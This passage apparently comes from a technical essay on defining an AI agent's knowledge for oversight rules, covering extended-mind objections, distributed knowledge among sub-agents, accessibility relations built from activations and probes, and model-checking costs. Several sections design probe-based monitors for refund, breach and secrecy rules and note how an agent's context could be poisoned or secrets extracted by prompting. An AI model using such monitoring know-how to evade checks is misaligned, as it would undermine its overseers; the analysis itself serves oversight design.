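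Otto automatically endorses what he reads. Many agents do something similar, as the earlier tests with corrupted tool results showed. A careful shop would want its agent to check old notes against the returns database, but that would weaken the case for counting the notes as the agent's beliefs. Clark accepts this consequence for Otto in *Memento's Revenge*, agreeing that the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if he became suspicious of it and started checking entries.

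Finally, Otto consciously endorsed each entry at some point, and the entry is there because he did. No model ever assessed Monday's warehouse message, since the scaffold saved it directly. The lack of endorsement may not matter much, because Clark and Chalmers call endorsement arguable as a condition and Clark's later list omits it.

An agent that searches its store before almost every refund might therefore have extended beliefs. Clark and Chalmers also allow for lapses, since Otto keeps his beliefs when he showers without the notebook. So perhaps the agent did believe, in the dispositional sense, that the item was back. But that belief didn't affect Tuesday's refund. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook because it drives Otto's current behaviour, and they illustrate this with Twin Otto, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook puts the museum there. A twin of the refund agent whose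 unopened file contained "not returned" would still issue the refund.

### Objections and replies

A common reply to the Otto story is that he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and acquires a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark answers that we could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. The extra step complicates both explanations for no gain, because neither Otto nor Inga normally thinks about where the information is kept. This answer is weaker for an agent that opens files with tool calls. Its log contains two steps, a decision to look and then the arrival of new text, and in the unopened-file case one step occurs without the other.

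Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being tightly connected to a mind does not make something part of it. They add that notebook entries get their meaning from convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that people can reason with imagined Venn diagrams, whose meaning is also conventional, and that what matters is how stored information guides behaviour. Khan and Lipizzi concede that no measurement of speed or reliability could refute Adams and Aizawa, and claim only that a fast store can fill the same role as the context window. Applied to language models, the argument from convention would also exclude the context window, because the meaning of its text is conventional too.

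Keith Butler locates the mind where the final decision happens, inside the head. Clark asks whether the mind would then shrink to the frontal lobes if they turned out to make that decision. For an AI agent, Butler's criterion would favour the single forward pass that picks the token. Kim Sterelny worries that notebooks sit in a shared space where other people can tamper with them. Clark answers that what matters is how far the user normally guards against tampering. A store that customers' messages can reach probably needs such guards, so by Clark's test, reading it would be more like perception than memory.

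This matters if the requirement is about belief, but it doesn't affect K in the information sense, where the specifier can decide to count the file as part of the agent.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that doesn't refer to minds. It comes from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. An agent externalizes memory if no agent of the same design and no greater capacity could do as well without certain informative marks in the environment. In one of the paper's grid-world tests, a simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path to the goal earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The agent has to observe the marks, so an unopened file would not qualify.

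### Facts split between sub-agents

At the scaffold boundary, a fact can be present without being in any one place. Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of p when the members' information, taken together, rules out every world where p is false. With R_i as the accessibility relation of agent i and D_G as the operator for group G,

D_G p is true at w if and only if p is true at every v such that w R_i v for every i in G.

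Suppose a shop is expecting two parcels, A and B, and exactly one has arrived. A customer's item is in one of them. An order agent has read which parcel holds the item, and a dock agent has read which parcel arrived. The item is in A, and A is the parcel that arrived.

| Item is in | Parcel at the shop | Item back? | Can the order agent rule this out? | Can the dock agent rule this out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
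| A | A | Yes | No | No |
| A | B | No | No | Yes |
| B | A | No | Yes | No |
| B | B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent's information allows one world where the item is back and one where it isn't, so neither agent knows that it is back. Only the world in the top row is consistent with both agents' information, so together they have distributed knowledge that the item is back.

If the four rows are equally likely, then before the agents exchange messages, a probe on either one can do no better than chance at detecting whether the item is back. Each agent's activations depend only on its own half, and whatever it has read there, the item is back half the time.

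Joining the two sets of activations into one long vector doesn't help a linear probe. Its score, before σ, is a constant plus a part f that depends on the order agent and a part g that depends on the dock agent. Without the constant, the scores of the two rows where the item is back add up to f(A) + g(A) + f(B) + g(B). The scores of the other two rows have the same sum, so the probe cannot put both of the first pair above a threshold and both of the second pair below it. A nonlinear classifier could separate the pairs, but only by computing a comparison that no agent has made.

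Whether distributed knowledge becomes any one agent's knowledge depends on what information each agent receives, so *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives knowledge operators from how the parts of a multi-agent system are connected. If both sub-agents report to a coordinator that issues refunds, the coordinator's context contains both halves and it knows the item is back, at least in the information sense. If neither reports, the coordinator could issue a correct refund only by luck. Distributed knowledge is therefore too weak a condition for permitting an action. A secrecy rule, however, should often forbid even distributed knowledge, because if a clinic's sub-agents separately hold a patient's first name and surname, a single message between them could cause a breach.

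### A working rule

A sensible rule is to count a component as part of the agent if changing its contents, with everything else held fixed, could change the action that the requirement governs. When the model starts writing the call to issue_refund, changing the unopened file makes no difference because, as Mainen stresses, the model has only its weights and its current input to work with. The file is therefore outside the agent, so K returned is false and Tuesday's refund breaks the rule. The whole context is inside, because a tool call takes many tokens and any text in the context may affect one of them.

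The file does count as part of the agent if the scaffold reads it before every refund and blocks the call when the entry is "not returned", because the file then affects whether money leaves the shop. The shop can check the file without a probe. Moses's theorem about preconditions also supports including the file, since the theorem does not cover an action that code outside the agent's local state can stop.

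An agent with a duty to report a breach can act until the deadline, so a security log that it could still open before then counts as part of the agent. For secrecy, the relevant action is any later disclosure, so the agent has to include every sub-agent whose messages could reach the output.

Experiments can help when it is unclear how the components are connected. Mainen scrambled the index of a 500-item store so that it pointed to the wrong pages, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which shows that the index affected its answers. Finding no change in a few trials would be weaker evidence that a component has no effect, because it might matter in other situations.

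The shop should write its choice into the specification. An entry for the refund rule might read: "The agent is the model and the text in its context when it begins the refund call. Memory files, databases and sub-agents are outside the agent, except for text from them that has entered this context." Someone still has to define a local state from this entry and decide what happens when the scaffold replaces old text with a summary. The entry also needs review whenever the scaffold changes, because adding or removing an automatic file check can move the boundary even if the model and its probe stay the same.

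## Building an accessibility relation from the model's activations

Once the shop has decided that the agent is the model and the text in its context, it can define the agent's local state. The activations are an obvious choice, since the model computes with them and a probe reads them. Any choice of local state yields an accessibility relation, but the shop could have written down the activation-based one without looking inside the model.

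### From local states to K

Computer scientists derive accessibility relations from interpreted systems. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, build these from the following parts:

- An environment state holds everything relevant outside the agents, such as where the item is and what the returns database shows.
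- A local state holds all the information that one agent can access at a given time.
- A global state combines the environment state with a local state for each agent.
- A run assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is one complete history of the shop.
- A point (r, m) is a run r together with a time m.
- An interpreted system is a set of runs plus a rule that gives the true propositions at each point.

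Points take over the role of possible worlds. If L(r, m) stands for the agent's local state at the point (r, m), then

(r, m) ~ (r′, m′) if and only if L(r, m) = L(r′, m′)

and K keeps its earlier truth clause, with ~ in place of R.

Suppose that in one run the item arrives, and at time 5 the agent has just read "returned". In another run a clerk scans the wrong parcel, and at time 7 the agent has just read the same word. If its local state is the same at both points, each is accessible from the other, although they belong to different histories and different times. K returned is then false at both. (Huang and van der Meyden also consider local states that include the time, or everything the agent has observed so far. The latter is perfect recall, which matters once the scaffold starts deleting text.)

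Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, call L a view function. L can be any function from points to local states, and the resulting accessibility relation is always an equivalence relation because equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Van der Meyden (2016), in *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*, specifies the view by listing the variables the agent observes, so two worlds are indistinguishable when those variables have the same values in both. For a language-model agent, the simplest choice is to let L(r, m) be the activations when the model begins the refund call.

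### Why exact sameness reduces to the context

A model with fixed weights computes its activations from its context, so the same context gives the same activations. Rounding can differ slightly between runs because real hardware can add numbers in a different order, but a sensible relation ignores this. It is less obvious whether two different contexts could also give the same activations. Many components of a transformer individually discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, a 2026 paper, points out that transformers are therefore not invertible in the strict sense, and counts them as invertible only when the inputs are restricted to sequences of real tokens.

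*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for such sequences, different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between the resulting vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

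One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, the vector for that token can separate them. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore produce a collision with probability zero. The probability stays zero after training, because a step of gradient descent does not map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume.

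The proof assumes a finite context length, smooth components and ordinary random starting weights. Someone could build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. Von Strauss (2025) adds in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the analysis doesn't cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision arithmetic. Most large models are probably trained with one or both, so experimental evidence is needed alongside the theorem.

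Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories and compared their activations in about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, defined as a distance below 0.000001. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, and still found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Given GPT-2 Small's activations at every position in one layer, their algorithm also recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, though each was only 20 tokens long. Von Strauss found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models either, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits produced a small number.

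If different contexts always give different activations, two points have the same activations exactly when they have the same context. So K p is true at a point if and only if p is true at every point with the same context, and the shop can compute the accessibility relation from the text alone. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, a September 2026 paper, defines accessibility from each agent's "view" and defines knowledge as probability one, without using activations.

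The collapse also removes the distinction between two of the boundaries the shop could have drawn. If attention fails to carry the word "returned" forward usefully, the single pass that writes the refund call seems to lack information that is in the context. But the last-token vector almost certainly still differs slightly from what it would have been with another word, and under exact sameness any difference counts, however small. An agent that has the right value in its context but fails to use it, as some of the agents in the geochemistry tests did, therefore still counts as knowing it.

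Under K, the agent also knows whatever follows from the context. Suppose a message contains the number 8,633, which is 89 × 97. The number is the same at every point with this context, so the agent knows that the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is 89. It would also know the factors of a 600-digit number, even if no computer could find them. Halpern and Pucella mention factoring products of large primes as something an agent with limited resources cannot do. Changing the accessibility relation would not solve this problem, since every such relation makes the agent logically omniscient.

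A coarser relation could still stop small, useless differences in the activations from counting as knowledge. There are at least three ways to define one: by distance, by a probe's answer or by the agent's future behaviour. All three keep every link between cases with identical activations and add more, so they can remove knowledge of a plain fact such as the return but never add it. If a false record would have produced the same context, K returned is false under all three.

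### Linking activations that are close

The first way is to choose a tolerance and link two points whenever the distance between their activations is within it. Williamson's models of inexact knowledge, described in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection* (Bonnay and Égré, 2006), work this way. An agent knows p at a world if p is true at every world within a fixed distance of it. The relation is reflexive, so factivity holds. It is also symmetric but not transitive, so no view function can produce it.

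Consider three points with two-dimensional activations and a tolerance of 6. Neighbouring points are 5 apart and the outer two are 10 apart.

| Point | Activations | Item back? | Accessible points | K returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | Yes | a, b | True |
| b | (3, 4) | Yes | a, b, c | False |
| c | (6, 8) | No | b, c | False |

As with the parcels on the scale, positive introspection fails at a, because the agent cannot rule out b, where K returned is false. Negative introspection also fails, at b. The agent does not know there that the item is back, but it cannot rule out a, where it does know, so it does not know that it doesn't know.

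One could restore both principles by taking the transitive closure, which links any two points connected by a chain of links. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (December 2025) combines ordinary indistinguishability with a relation that treats worlds as the same when they look the same to the agent given the propositions it is currently considering. It then uses a transitive closure to obtain an equivalence relation for explicit knowledge. Closure is risky with a distance tolerance. It would link a to c, making K returned false at all three points. If the activations across all the shop's runs form a chain without large gaps, closure links every point to every other, and the agent knows only what is true at every point.

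Bonnay and Égré keep the relation and change the truth clause. To evaluate K K returned at a, their semantics evaluates the second K from a again rather than from b. The formula is then true at a, and K ¬K returned is true at b. They defend this on psychological grounds, arguing that what people know about their own visual knowledge need not depend on how sharp their eyesight is. Whether a language model has similarly separate access to what it knows is an empirical question.

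Halpern denies that indistinguishability is intransitive. His *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2018) describes a robot that tastes coffee with a slightly unreliable sensor that measures sugar in steps of ten grains. Because cups with the same amount of sugar can give adjacent readings, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one step. These reports are intransitive, but having the same reading is transitive. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, follows Halpern and proposes a different margin for error that blocks Williamson's argument against positive introspection. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* also rejects that argument, on the grounds that an observation changes what the agent knows, so a model must separate the situations before and after it.

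Halpern's reply seems right for language models. Activations are like the sensor readings, and the next layer computes with their exact values. An outsider chooses the tolerance for comparing two states, so the choice needs some justification from what the model does with the difference between them.

The tolerance is also hard to choose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, so a tolerance that links many prompts in one layer might link none in another. Von Strauss attributes this kind of growth to the vectors getting longer, and found that distances stay roughly stable across layers after rescaling. Among the pairs hardest to separate, the distance per differing token shrank as contexts grew longer, so in a long conversation a tolerance might link a record marked "returned" to one marked "not returned".

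Rounding every activation to a grid would avoid the intransitivity, because a rounded vector is a view function. But even 4-bit rounding merged only a few prompts, so the grid would have to be very coarse to merge many.

### Grouping points by a probe's answer

A probe's output is also a view function. If L(r, m) is the probe's output for "The item was returned", the relation puts all points where the output is "yes" in one group and all points where it is "no" in another. This is an equivalence relation, so both introspection principles hold.

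Suppose the system has 500 points in the "yes" group. The item is back at 480 of them and missing at the other 20, so a "yes" is right 96% of the time. But every point in the group is accessible from every other, including the 20 where the item is missing. K returned is therefore false at all 500 points. One false positive would have the same effect as 20. (A later section considers operators that tolerate a small probability of error.)

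The group also mixes points that differ in every other respect. It contains conversations with hundreds of customers, so under this relation the agent does not know which customer it is talking to, even when the customer's name appears in the conversation.

More probes can help. A second probe might detect whether the record came from a warehouse scan, and split the 500 points into 400 where the item is always back and 100 that contain all 20 errors. K returned is then true at the 400 points and false at the 100. But if the shop works from a sample of cases, a split can also produce a group without errors by chance. Five cases drawn at random from the 500 would include no errors about 81% of the time. With enough irrelevant probes, most cases would end up in small groups without errors, and the agent would seem to know about nearly every return.

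*Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, a March 2026 paper, defines an observation model as a function from a system's internal state to what a supervisor sees. A probe's answer fits this definition, so the groups formed by the relation based on it are better interpreted as describing what a supervisor who sees only that answer can know about the return. The agent may know more. Suppose that at 450 of the 480 true points, the item is also back at every point with the same context. Under exact sameness, at those 450 points the agent knows the item is back, but a supervisor who sees only "yes" doesn't know it at any of them.

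This gives a test for soundness on the refund question. Points with the same activations get the same answer, so every point the agent cannot rule out from a "yes" point is also a "yes" point. As long as the item is back at every "yes" point, the agent knows it is back whenever the probe answers yes. Soundness fails at any "yes" point where the item is missing. The shop can therefore keep the agent's relation unchanged and treat the probe as a separate predicate, X.

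Al-Bataineh (2017), in *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine faults*, makes a similar comparison for protocols that coordinate databases. The designer proposes a condition on an agent's variables, and software checks whether it is equivalent to K at the moment the program uses it. If it isn't, the software produces a run where one is true and the other is false, and the designer revises the condition. Each of the refund probe's 20 false positives is a run of this kind.

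### Grouping points by future behaviour

The remaining option is to link two points when the agent would behave the same way from both. To test this, the shop has to choose a set of continuations and compare the agent's most likely action after each. A continuation might be a request to issue the refund now, a question about where the item is, or a message from the customer admitting that the parcel is still at home. Comparing exact next-token probabilities would not help, because different activations usually give slightly different probabilities, and the relation would reduce to the context again.

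Suppose the shop's records are never wrong, and two points differ only in whether the record in the context reads "returned" or "not returned". One agent refunds anyone who asks politely and gives vague answers to questions about the item. It behaves the same way from both points, so the relation links them and K returned is false. Another agent gives a refund only when the record reads "returned". Because its behavior differs between the two points, the relation separates them, and K returned can be true at the point where the record reads "returned". The operator now depends on whether the record affects what the agent does, which is what a shop would want from a rule for permitting refunds.

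This relation can be dangerous for a secrecy rule. If a clinic's agent has read a patient's name but doesn't reveal it in any test, it behaves the same way whatever the name is. The relation therefore links points where the name differs, so K name is false, and the rule counts as satisfied until someone finds a prompt that extracts the name. Using too few test continuations has the same effect, because the relation then links points that differ only on an untested continuation.

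The relation also fails to solve the factoring problem. An agent that cannot factor 8,633 can still repeat the number when asked. It would respond differently if the number were 8,639, so the relation separates those two points. Once the relation has singled out the points where the number is 8,633, the agent counts as knowing its factors under the truth clause. The shop could test only questions about factors, but then it would need a different relation for each subject, and no single K would cover them all.

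### The points that activations leave open

All of these relations take the set of points as given. Huang and van der Meyden's method generates that set from a transition model, which lists the possible states, the initial states, what each agent observes in each state, which states can follow which, and which propositions are true in each. Every path from an initial state gives a run. For the refund agent, someone has to write down that parcels arrive, clerks scan them, and perhaps that clerks sometimes scan the wrong one. Leaving out that last transition has the same effect as deleting the world Error from the earlier model.

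Van der Meyden uses David Chaum's dining cryptographers puzzle as an example of how much can depend on the initial states. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has already paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether it was the NSA without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours flips a coin that only those two can see, and each cryptographer announces whether the two coins in view match, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. The number of "different" announcements is odd if a cryptographer paid and even if the NSA did.

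This works only because the model excludes initial states in which two cryptographers paid. If two had paid, two announcements would be reversed and the count would be even, just as if the NSA had paid. So when a cryptographer who did not pay hears an even count, whether she knows that the NSA paid depends on which initial states the model allows. Examining her brain would not settle this, just as examining a refund agent's activations cannot settle whether clerks ever scan the wrong parcel.

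A log of past runs is a poor substitute for the transition model. Nearly every conversation has its own order number or wording, so in a log of 10,000 conversations perhaps no two refund calls have the same activations. Each point is then accessible only from itself, and K p is true wherever p is true. The agent therefore counts as knowing every truth, including that the item is back when it only guessed correctly. Coarser relations avoid this extreme, but they still cannot include a mistake that never appeared in the log.

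Learning the relation still requires a list of possible situations. Sulc notes that the accessibility relation is usually the hard part to write down, and has a neural network learn it without labelled links. In one example, a car is waiting at a red light, and the worlds are the situations it could be in next. Training determines the links between these worlds, which represent how far each situation is permitted.

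The set of points also depends on the rules the agent follows. Suppose the order history in the context contains the line "refund issued". This line shows that the item was back at the time if a monitor blocks every refund for a missing item, but not if there is no monitor. Adding the monitor can change what the agent knows without changing its context, weights or activations, so the shop has to generate the runs again whenever the rules change.

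### Facts stored in the weights

The refund agent may also rely on facts that it learned in training, such as the shop's 30-day limit on returns. Suppose the points differ only in what happens to parcels and messages. The limit is then 30 days at every point, so the agent knows this under K, even if the model is untrained or its messages to customers always give the limit as 14 days.

Adding points where the limit is 14 days creates the opposite problem if the weights stay the same. A context that doesn't mention the limit gives the same activations whichever limit is in force, so under K the agent does not know the limit, even if it correctly answers "30 days" every time.

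To avoid both results, the runs have to start before training. The shop sets a 30-day limit in some runs and a 14-day limit in others, and the training text states the correct limit in each. Training then produces different weights, so the local state has to include the weights as well as the activations. The agent knows that the limit is 30 days if it is 30 days at every point with the same weights and context. A developer could approximate these runs for one fact by fine-tuning a few copies of the model on altered text, but nobody could do this for everything a large model has read.

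Exact sameness would probably cause the same trouble here as it does with prompts. If different training texts almost always produce different weights, the agent knows whatever its training text settles, including sentences that it saw once and cannot recall. (The theorem about prompts does not cover this case, since it concerns what a model computes after its weights are fixed.)

*Knowing the Model*, a 2016 paper, offers a way to avoid varying the weights. In its epistemic models, a sentence can be true at every accessible state without the agent knowing it. The accessibility relation is still an equivalence relation, but it no longer determines what the agent knows. The 30-day limit could hold at every point while K applied to it is false for an untrained model. The shop would then have to specify separately which of these constant facts the agent knows, using evidence from the model itself,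 perhaps from a probe.

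## Fixing the moment of knowledge and how much the agent remembers

The refund agent's context grows with every message and shrinks whenever the scaffold deletes text, so the agent may know that the item was returned and no longer know it a minute later. A knowledge requirement therefore has to specify when the shop should check it, and the model of the system has to represent what the agent still remembers at that point.

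### Current observation, clock and perfect recall

Huang and van der Meyden build the local state from the agent's observations. If o(m) is what the agent observes at time m, the usual options are:

| Semantics | Local state at time m |
|---|---|
| Current observation | o(m) |
| Observation plus clock | (m, o(m)) |
| Synchronous perfect recall | o(0), o(1), …, o(m) |

"Synchronous" means that the agent always knows the time, which here it can get by counting its observations.

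A simplified version of a puzzle from *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) distinguishes all three. One of coins 1 to 5 is fake and may be lighter or heavier than the others, while coin 6 is genuine. The agent always weighs coins 1 and 2 against coins 5 and 6, and then coin 1 against coin 2. It sees only which way the balance tips, and the left side is lighter both times.

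After the second weighing, an agent with only its current observation cannot tell which weighing it is seeing. If it is the first, coin 1 or 2 is light or coin 5 is heavy, and if it is the second, coin 1 is light or coin 2 is heavy. The false coin could therefore be 1, 2 or 5. A clock tells the agent that this is the second weighing, which leaves coins 1 and 2. With perfect recall, the agent also remembers the first result, which rules out a heavy coin 2 because that would have made the left side heavier. The false coin is therefore coin 1.

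A scaffold that sends the model only the latest message gives it the current observation, and adding the date gives it a clock. Huang and van der Meyden (2011), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, point out that many protocols need clocks, for instance to handle timeouts. Applying the shop's 30-day limit on returns also requires a clock, because an agent that sees the order date but not today's date cannot know whether the limit has passed.

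### When knowledge lasts

An agent has perfect recall if, whenever its local state is the same at two points, it has also gone through the same sequence of local states to get there, ignoring immediate repeats. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, give this definition and show that it connects knowledge with time. In systems with both perfect recall and synchrony, the following axiom holds:

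K ○p → ○K p

The circle means "at the next moment". If the agent knows that p will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment it knows p.

Suppose the agent knows at time m that p will be true next. Take any run that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one at time m + 1. Because the agent remembers its past and knows the time, it could not distinguish the two runs at time m either. So p is true at m + 1 in the other run too. This holds for every such run, so the agent knows p at m + 1.

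The axiom can fail if the agent forgets. For example, the agent might read that a courier will hand over the item at the next moment, then lose the message before then. The axiom can also fail for an agent that has perfect recall but no clock. Suppose the item arrives at time 1 in every run and the agent's local state never changes. The agent has perfect recall because it has only ever had one local state. At time 0 it knows that the item will be back at the next moment, because this is true at every point. At time 1 the item is back, but the agent doesn't know this because it cannot rule out that it is still time 0.

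The axiom doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps knowing whatever it knows now, since the fact itself may change. For example, the item's location can change if the shop sends the parcel out again. But if "returned" means that the item has come back at some time, it stays true once it is true. For such facts, a second principle from Halpern and colleagues is enough: K G p → G K p, where G means "from now on". This principle assumes perfect recall but no clock. So if K returned ever goes from true to false, the agent has forgotten something.

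### What scaffolds keep and delete

An untruncated context behaves like perfect recall of text, because the current context begins with each earlier one. If two conversations have the same context now, they also had the same context at every earlier token.

The model may still fail to use that text, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in the 2026 geochemistry tests. Von Strauss's 2025 measurements also suggest that a differing token can leave a fainter trace in a longer context. Neither result measures how often an agent overlooks an old return record in a long conversation. The shop would have to test that on its own transcripts, for example by moving the same record progressively further back and checking whether the agent's decisions still follow it.

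Truncation gives something close to bounded recall, as described in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020), where the local state is a fixed number of the latest observations. In the paper's example, a train should leave the queue for a tunnel after waiting three time steps, but with too short a window it cannot tell how long it has waited. A refund agent that sees only the last ten messages loses the database's reply after ten more have arrived. Language-model windows are usually limited by tokens rather than messages, so a single long tool reply can push out many short messages.

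Like a wider boundary, a longer window can only add to the agent's knowledge of plain facts, provided the runs stay the same. But in practice, changing the window also changes what the model writes and does, and so changes the runs.

A summary that replaces the transcript gives the agent neither a window nor perfect recall. It may keep a fact from the first message and drop one from the latest, which a window would not do, and different transcripts can lead to the same summary, which perfect recall rules out.

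Summaries can also be wrong. If a language model writes the summary by sampling, and the possible runs include every text it could produce, then in some runs the summary says "item returned" when the record in the transcript says "not returned". So K returned is false after the summary, even when the summary is correct. The shop could exclude such runs from the model, as it might exclude wrong database records, but it would need evidence that the summariser doesn't make this mistake. It would be safer for ordinary code to copy the database's reply into the new context. Al-Bataineh does something similar in database protocols, using "history variables" to carry information about past observations into the current state.

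Some scaffolds also delete the model's reasoning between turns. Suppose the agent reads the return record and a long refund policy, works out that a refund is due, and then loses this reasoning when the customer sends another message. The record and the policy are still in the context, so under K the agent still knows that a refund is due. Deleting reasoning never changes K for facts about the parcel, because the model produced the reasoning from context it still has and from random choices that carry no information about the parcel. But the agent has lost its conclusion and may reach a different one next time. A test for belief could detect this loss. If the scaffold deletes tool results along with the reasoning, K can change too.

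### Tokens, model calls and tool events

Time in an interpreted system is just a count, and the shop has to decide what counts as one step.

| Clock | One step | What the clock can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The model reads or writes one token | The order of outside events that happen between two tokens |
| Model call | The model receives a prompt and completes its reply | Whether the agent worked out that the item was back before or after it decided to refund |
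| Tool event | A tool receives a call or returns a result | A customer's message admitting that the parcel is still at home |

Only the token clock can identify the state from which the model begins the refund call. But on that clock, a rule that the agent must report a breach "at the next moment" would give it one token to do so, and sub-agents running in parallel have no common token count. A clock based on tool events matches the logs that systems such as Agent-C already keep, and it gives sub-agents a shared order if one scaffold runs all their tools.

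The choice of clock can also give an agent knowledge. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, use synchronous perfect recall to ask whether a rejected job applicant knows what would have secured an offer. Their definition compares only histories of the same length, so an agent knows how many steps have passed. This is harmless if the steps are tokens in an untruncated context, because identical contexts have the same length. But suppose the steps are tool events, including warehouse scans that the agent cannot see, and every item is back by the tenth event. Then K returned is true at the tenth event, even if nothing in the agent's context mentions the return or the count. The shop should either put the count in the context or let the accessibility relation link points at different times.

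### A refund in six steps

In the following trace, the agent again consists of the model and the text in its context, and the returns records are never wrong. The last two columns compare a scaffold that keeps the whole transcript with one that writes a summary at step 5.

| Step | What happens | K returned, full transcript | K returned, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first prompt ends with the customer's claim to have sent the item back | False | False |
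| 2 | The agent queries the returns database | False | False |
| 3 | The database replies "returned" | True | True |
| 4 | The agent reasons that a refund is due | True | True |
| 5 | The customer sends another message, and the second scaffold replaces the earlier text with "Customer wants a refund; order checked" | True | False |
| 6 | The agent writes the token that opens the issue_refund call | True | False |

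A monitor that reads K returned at the end of the first prompt would block this refund under either scaffold, because the agent hasn't looked anything up yet. If the monitor read it during the reasoning at step 4 and stored the answer, it would allow the refund under both. But the second agent could have received the same summary after a reply of "not returned", so at step 6 it no longer knows that the item was returned. Of these three moments, only the opening of the tool call gives the right answer in both columns.

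Suppose the agent also reasons in step 6 before it opens the call. K returned has the same truth value at the end of the step 6 prompt and at the token that opens the call, because the model's own reasoning adds no new information about the parcel. A probe's score can still change between those two points. The agent might at first overlook the return record and then find it, or it might start out right and then confuse two orders.

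For a permission, the shop should therefore read the probe at the last token before the one that opens the call, because the model uses the activations there to decide whether to begin it. If the customer has several orders, the shop should read again after the model has written the order number and before the scaffold runs the call. (Each position has different text before it, and probes can be sensitive to that text.)

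For a duty to report breaches, the monitor should take a reading after every message or tool result that could reveal a breach, and store the first "yes" outside the agent. If it takes a reading only when the report is due, a summary that drops the security alert cancels the duty. The rule should require the agent to report a breach if it has known of one at any time since its last report.

For secrecy, the monitor should take a reading whenever new text enters the context, and again before any output leaves the system. Deleting the patient's name afterwards doesn't undo the violation, because the agent may already have passed it on or saved it in a note. Belardinelli and colleagues observe that security analyses normally assume an intruder remembers every message it has seen. The clinic should assume the same of its agent, even if the scaffold truncates the context.

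### What perfect recall costs to check

A model checker is a program that takes a finite transition model and a formula and determines whether the formula holds in every run. Perfect recall makes this harder because each local state is then a whole history, and the number of possible histories is unlimited.

The standard solution, which Cohen and Lomuscio describe in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, is to track the set of states the agent considers possible. At each step, the checker replaces the states in this set with their possible successors and removes those that conflict with the new observation. A model with 5 states has 2⁵ = 32 such sets. If the formula is about whether the agent knows that a supervisor knows something, the checker has to build sets out of these sets, and the number grows to at least 2³² = 4,294,967,296. Each further level of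 knowledge about knowledge adds another exponent.

The refund rule avoids this growth. To refute G(refund → K returned), the checker only needs to find two runs that look the same to the agent throughout, where the first ends in a refund and the second ends with the item missing. It can follow both runs side by side by tracking pairs of states. With 100 states, there are 10,000 pairs but about 10³⁰ sets of states. More generally, Cohen and Lomuscio prove that if no K falls under a negation, the checking time is polynomial in the number of states, however deeply the Ks are nested.

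The checker can refute the secrecy rule G ¬K name only by showing that all the runs that look the same to the agent agree on the name. Two runs are not enough to show this, and Cohen and Lomuscio's bound for such rules is exponential in the number of states. The duty G(K breach → report) has the same bound, because a K to the left of an arrow counts as negated. By these bounds, permissions take the least computation to verify of the three rules.

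Bounded recall is a compromise. Belardinelli and colleagues show that with a fixed window the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same class as with the current observation alone. (Problems in this class need memory that grows only polynomially with the input, though they may need a great deal of time.) In practice, larger windows still take much longer. For a protocol where a receiver acknowledges three different numbers in a row, their software took 0.3 seconds to build the model with a window of 2, 10 seconds with 3 and 504 seconds with 4. A context of many thousands of tokens is far too long for this method. The shop would have to check a small model whose steps are tool events with a few possible results, and then argue separately that the real agent behaves like the model.

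Rules for several agents may also mention common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge is hard to achieve. Cohen and Lomuscio give the example of a channel that delivers a message either at once or one step later. After the receiver has held the message for n steps, there are only n levels of "the receiver knows that the sender knows", so the two never reach common knowledge that it has arrived.

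Shilov and Garanina report that model checking under synchronous perfect recall is undecidable for at least two agents and a language with both common knowledge and "until", the operator from which logicians define "always". Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. In outline, the proof relies on the fact that something is common knowledge at a point if it is true at every point reachable from there through any chain of the agents' accessibility links. A history of n steps can represent a computer's memory with n cells, and one can design a system in which a link for one agent followed by a link for the other leads from one state of this memory to the next. Determining what is common knowledge at time n then amounts to determining whether a program with n cells of memory ever halts. With "until", a single formula can express this question for every n at once,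 and no algorithm can answer it for all programs.

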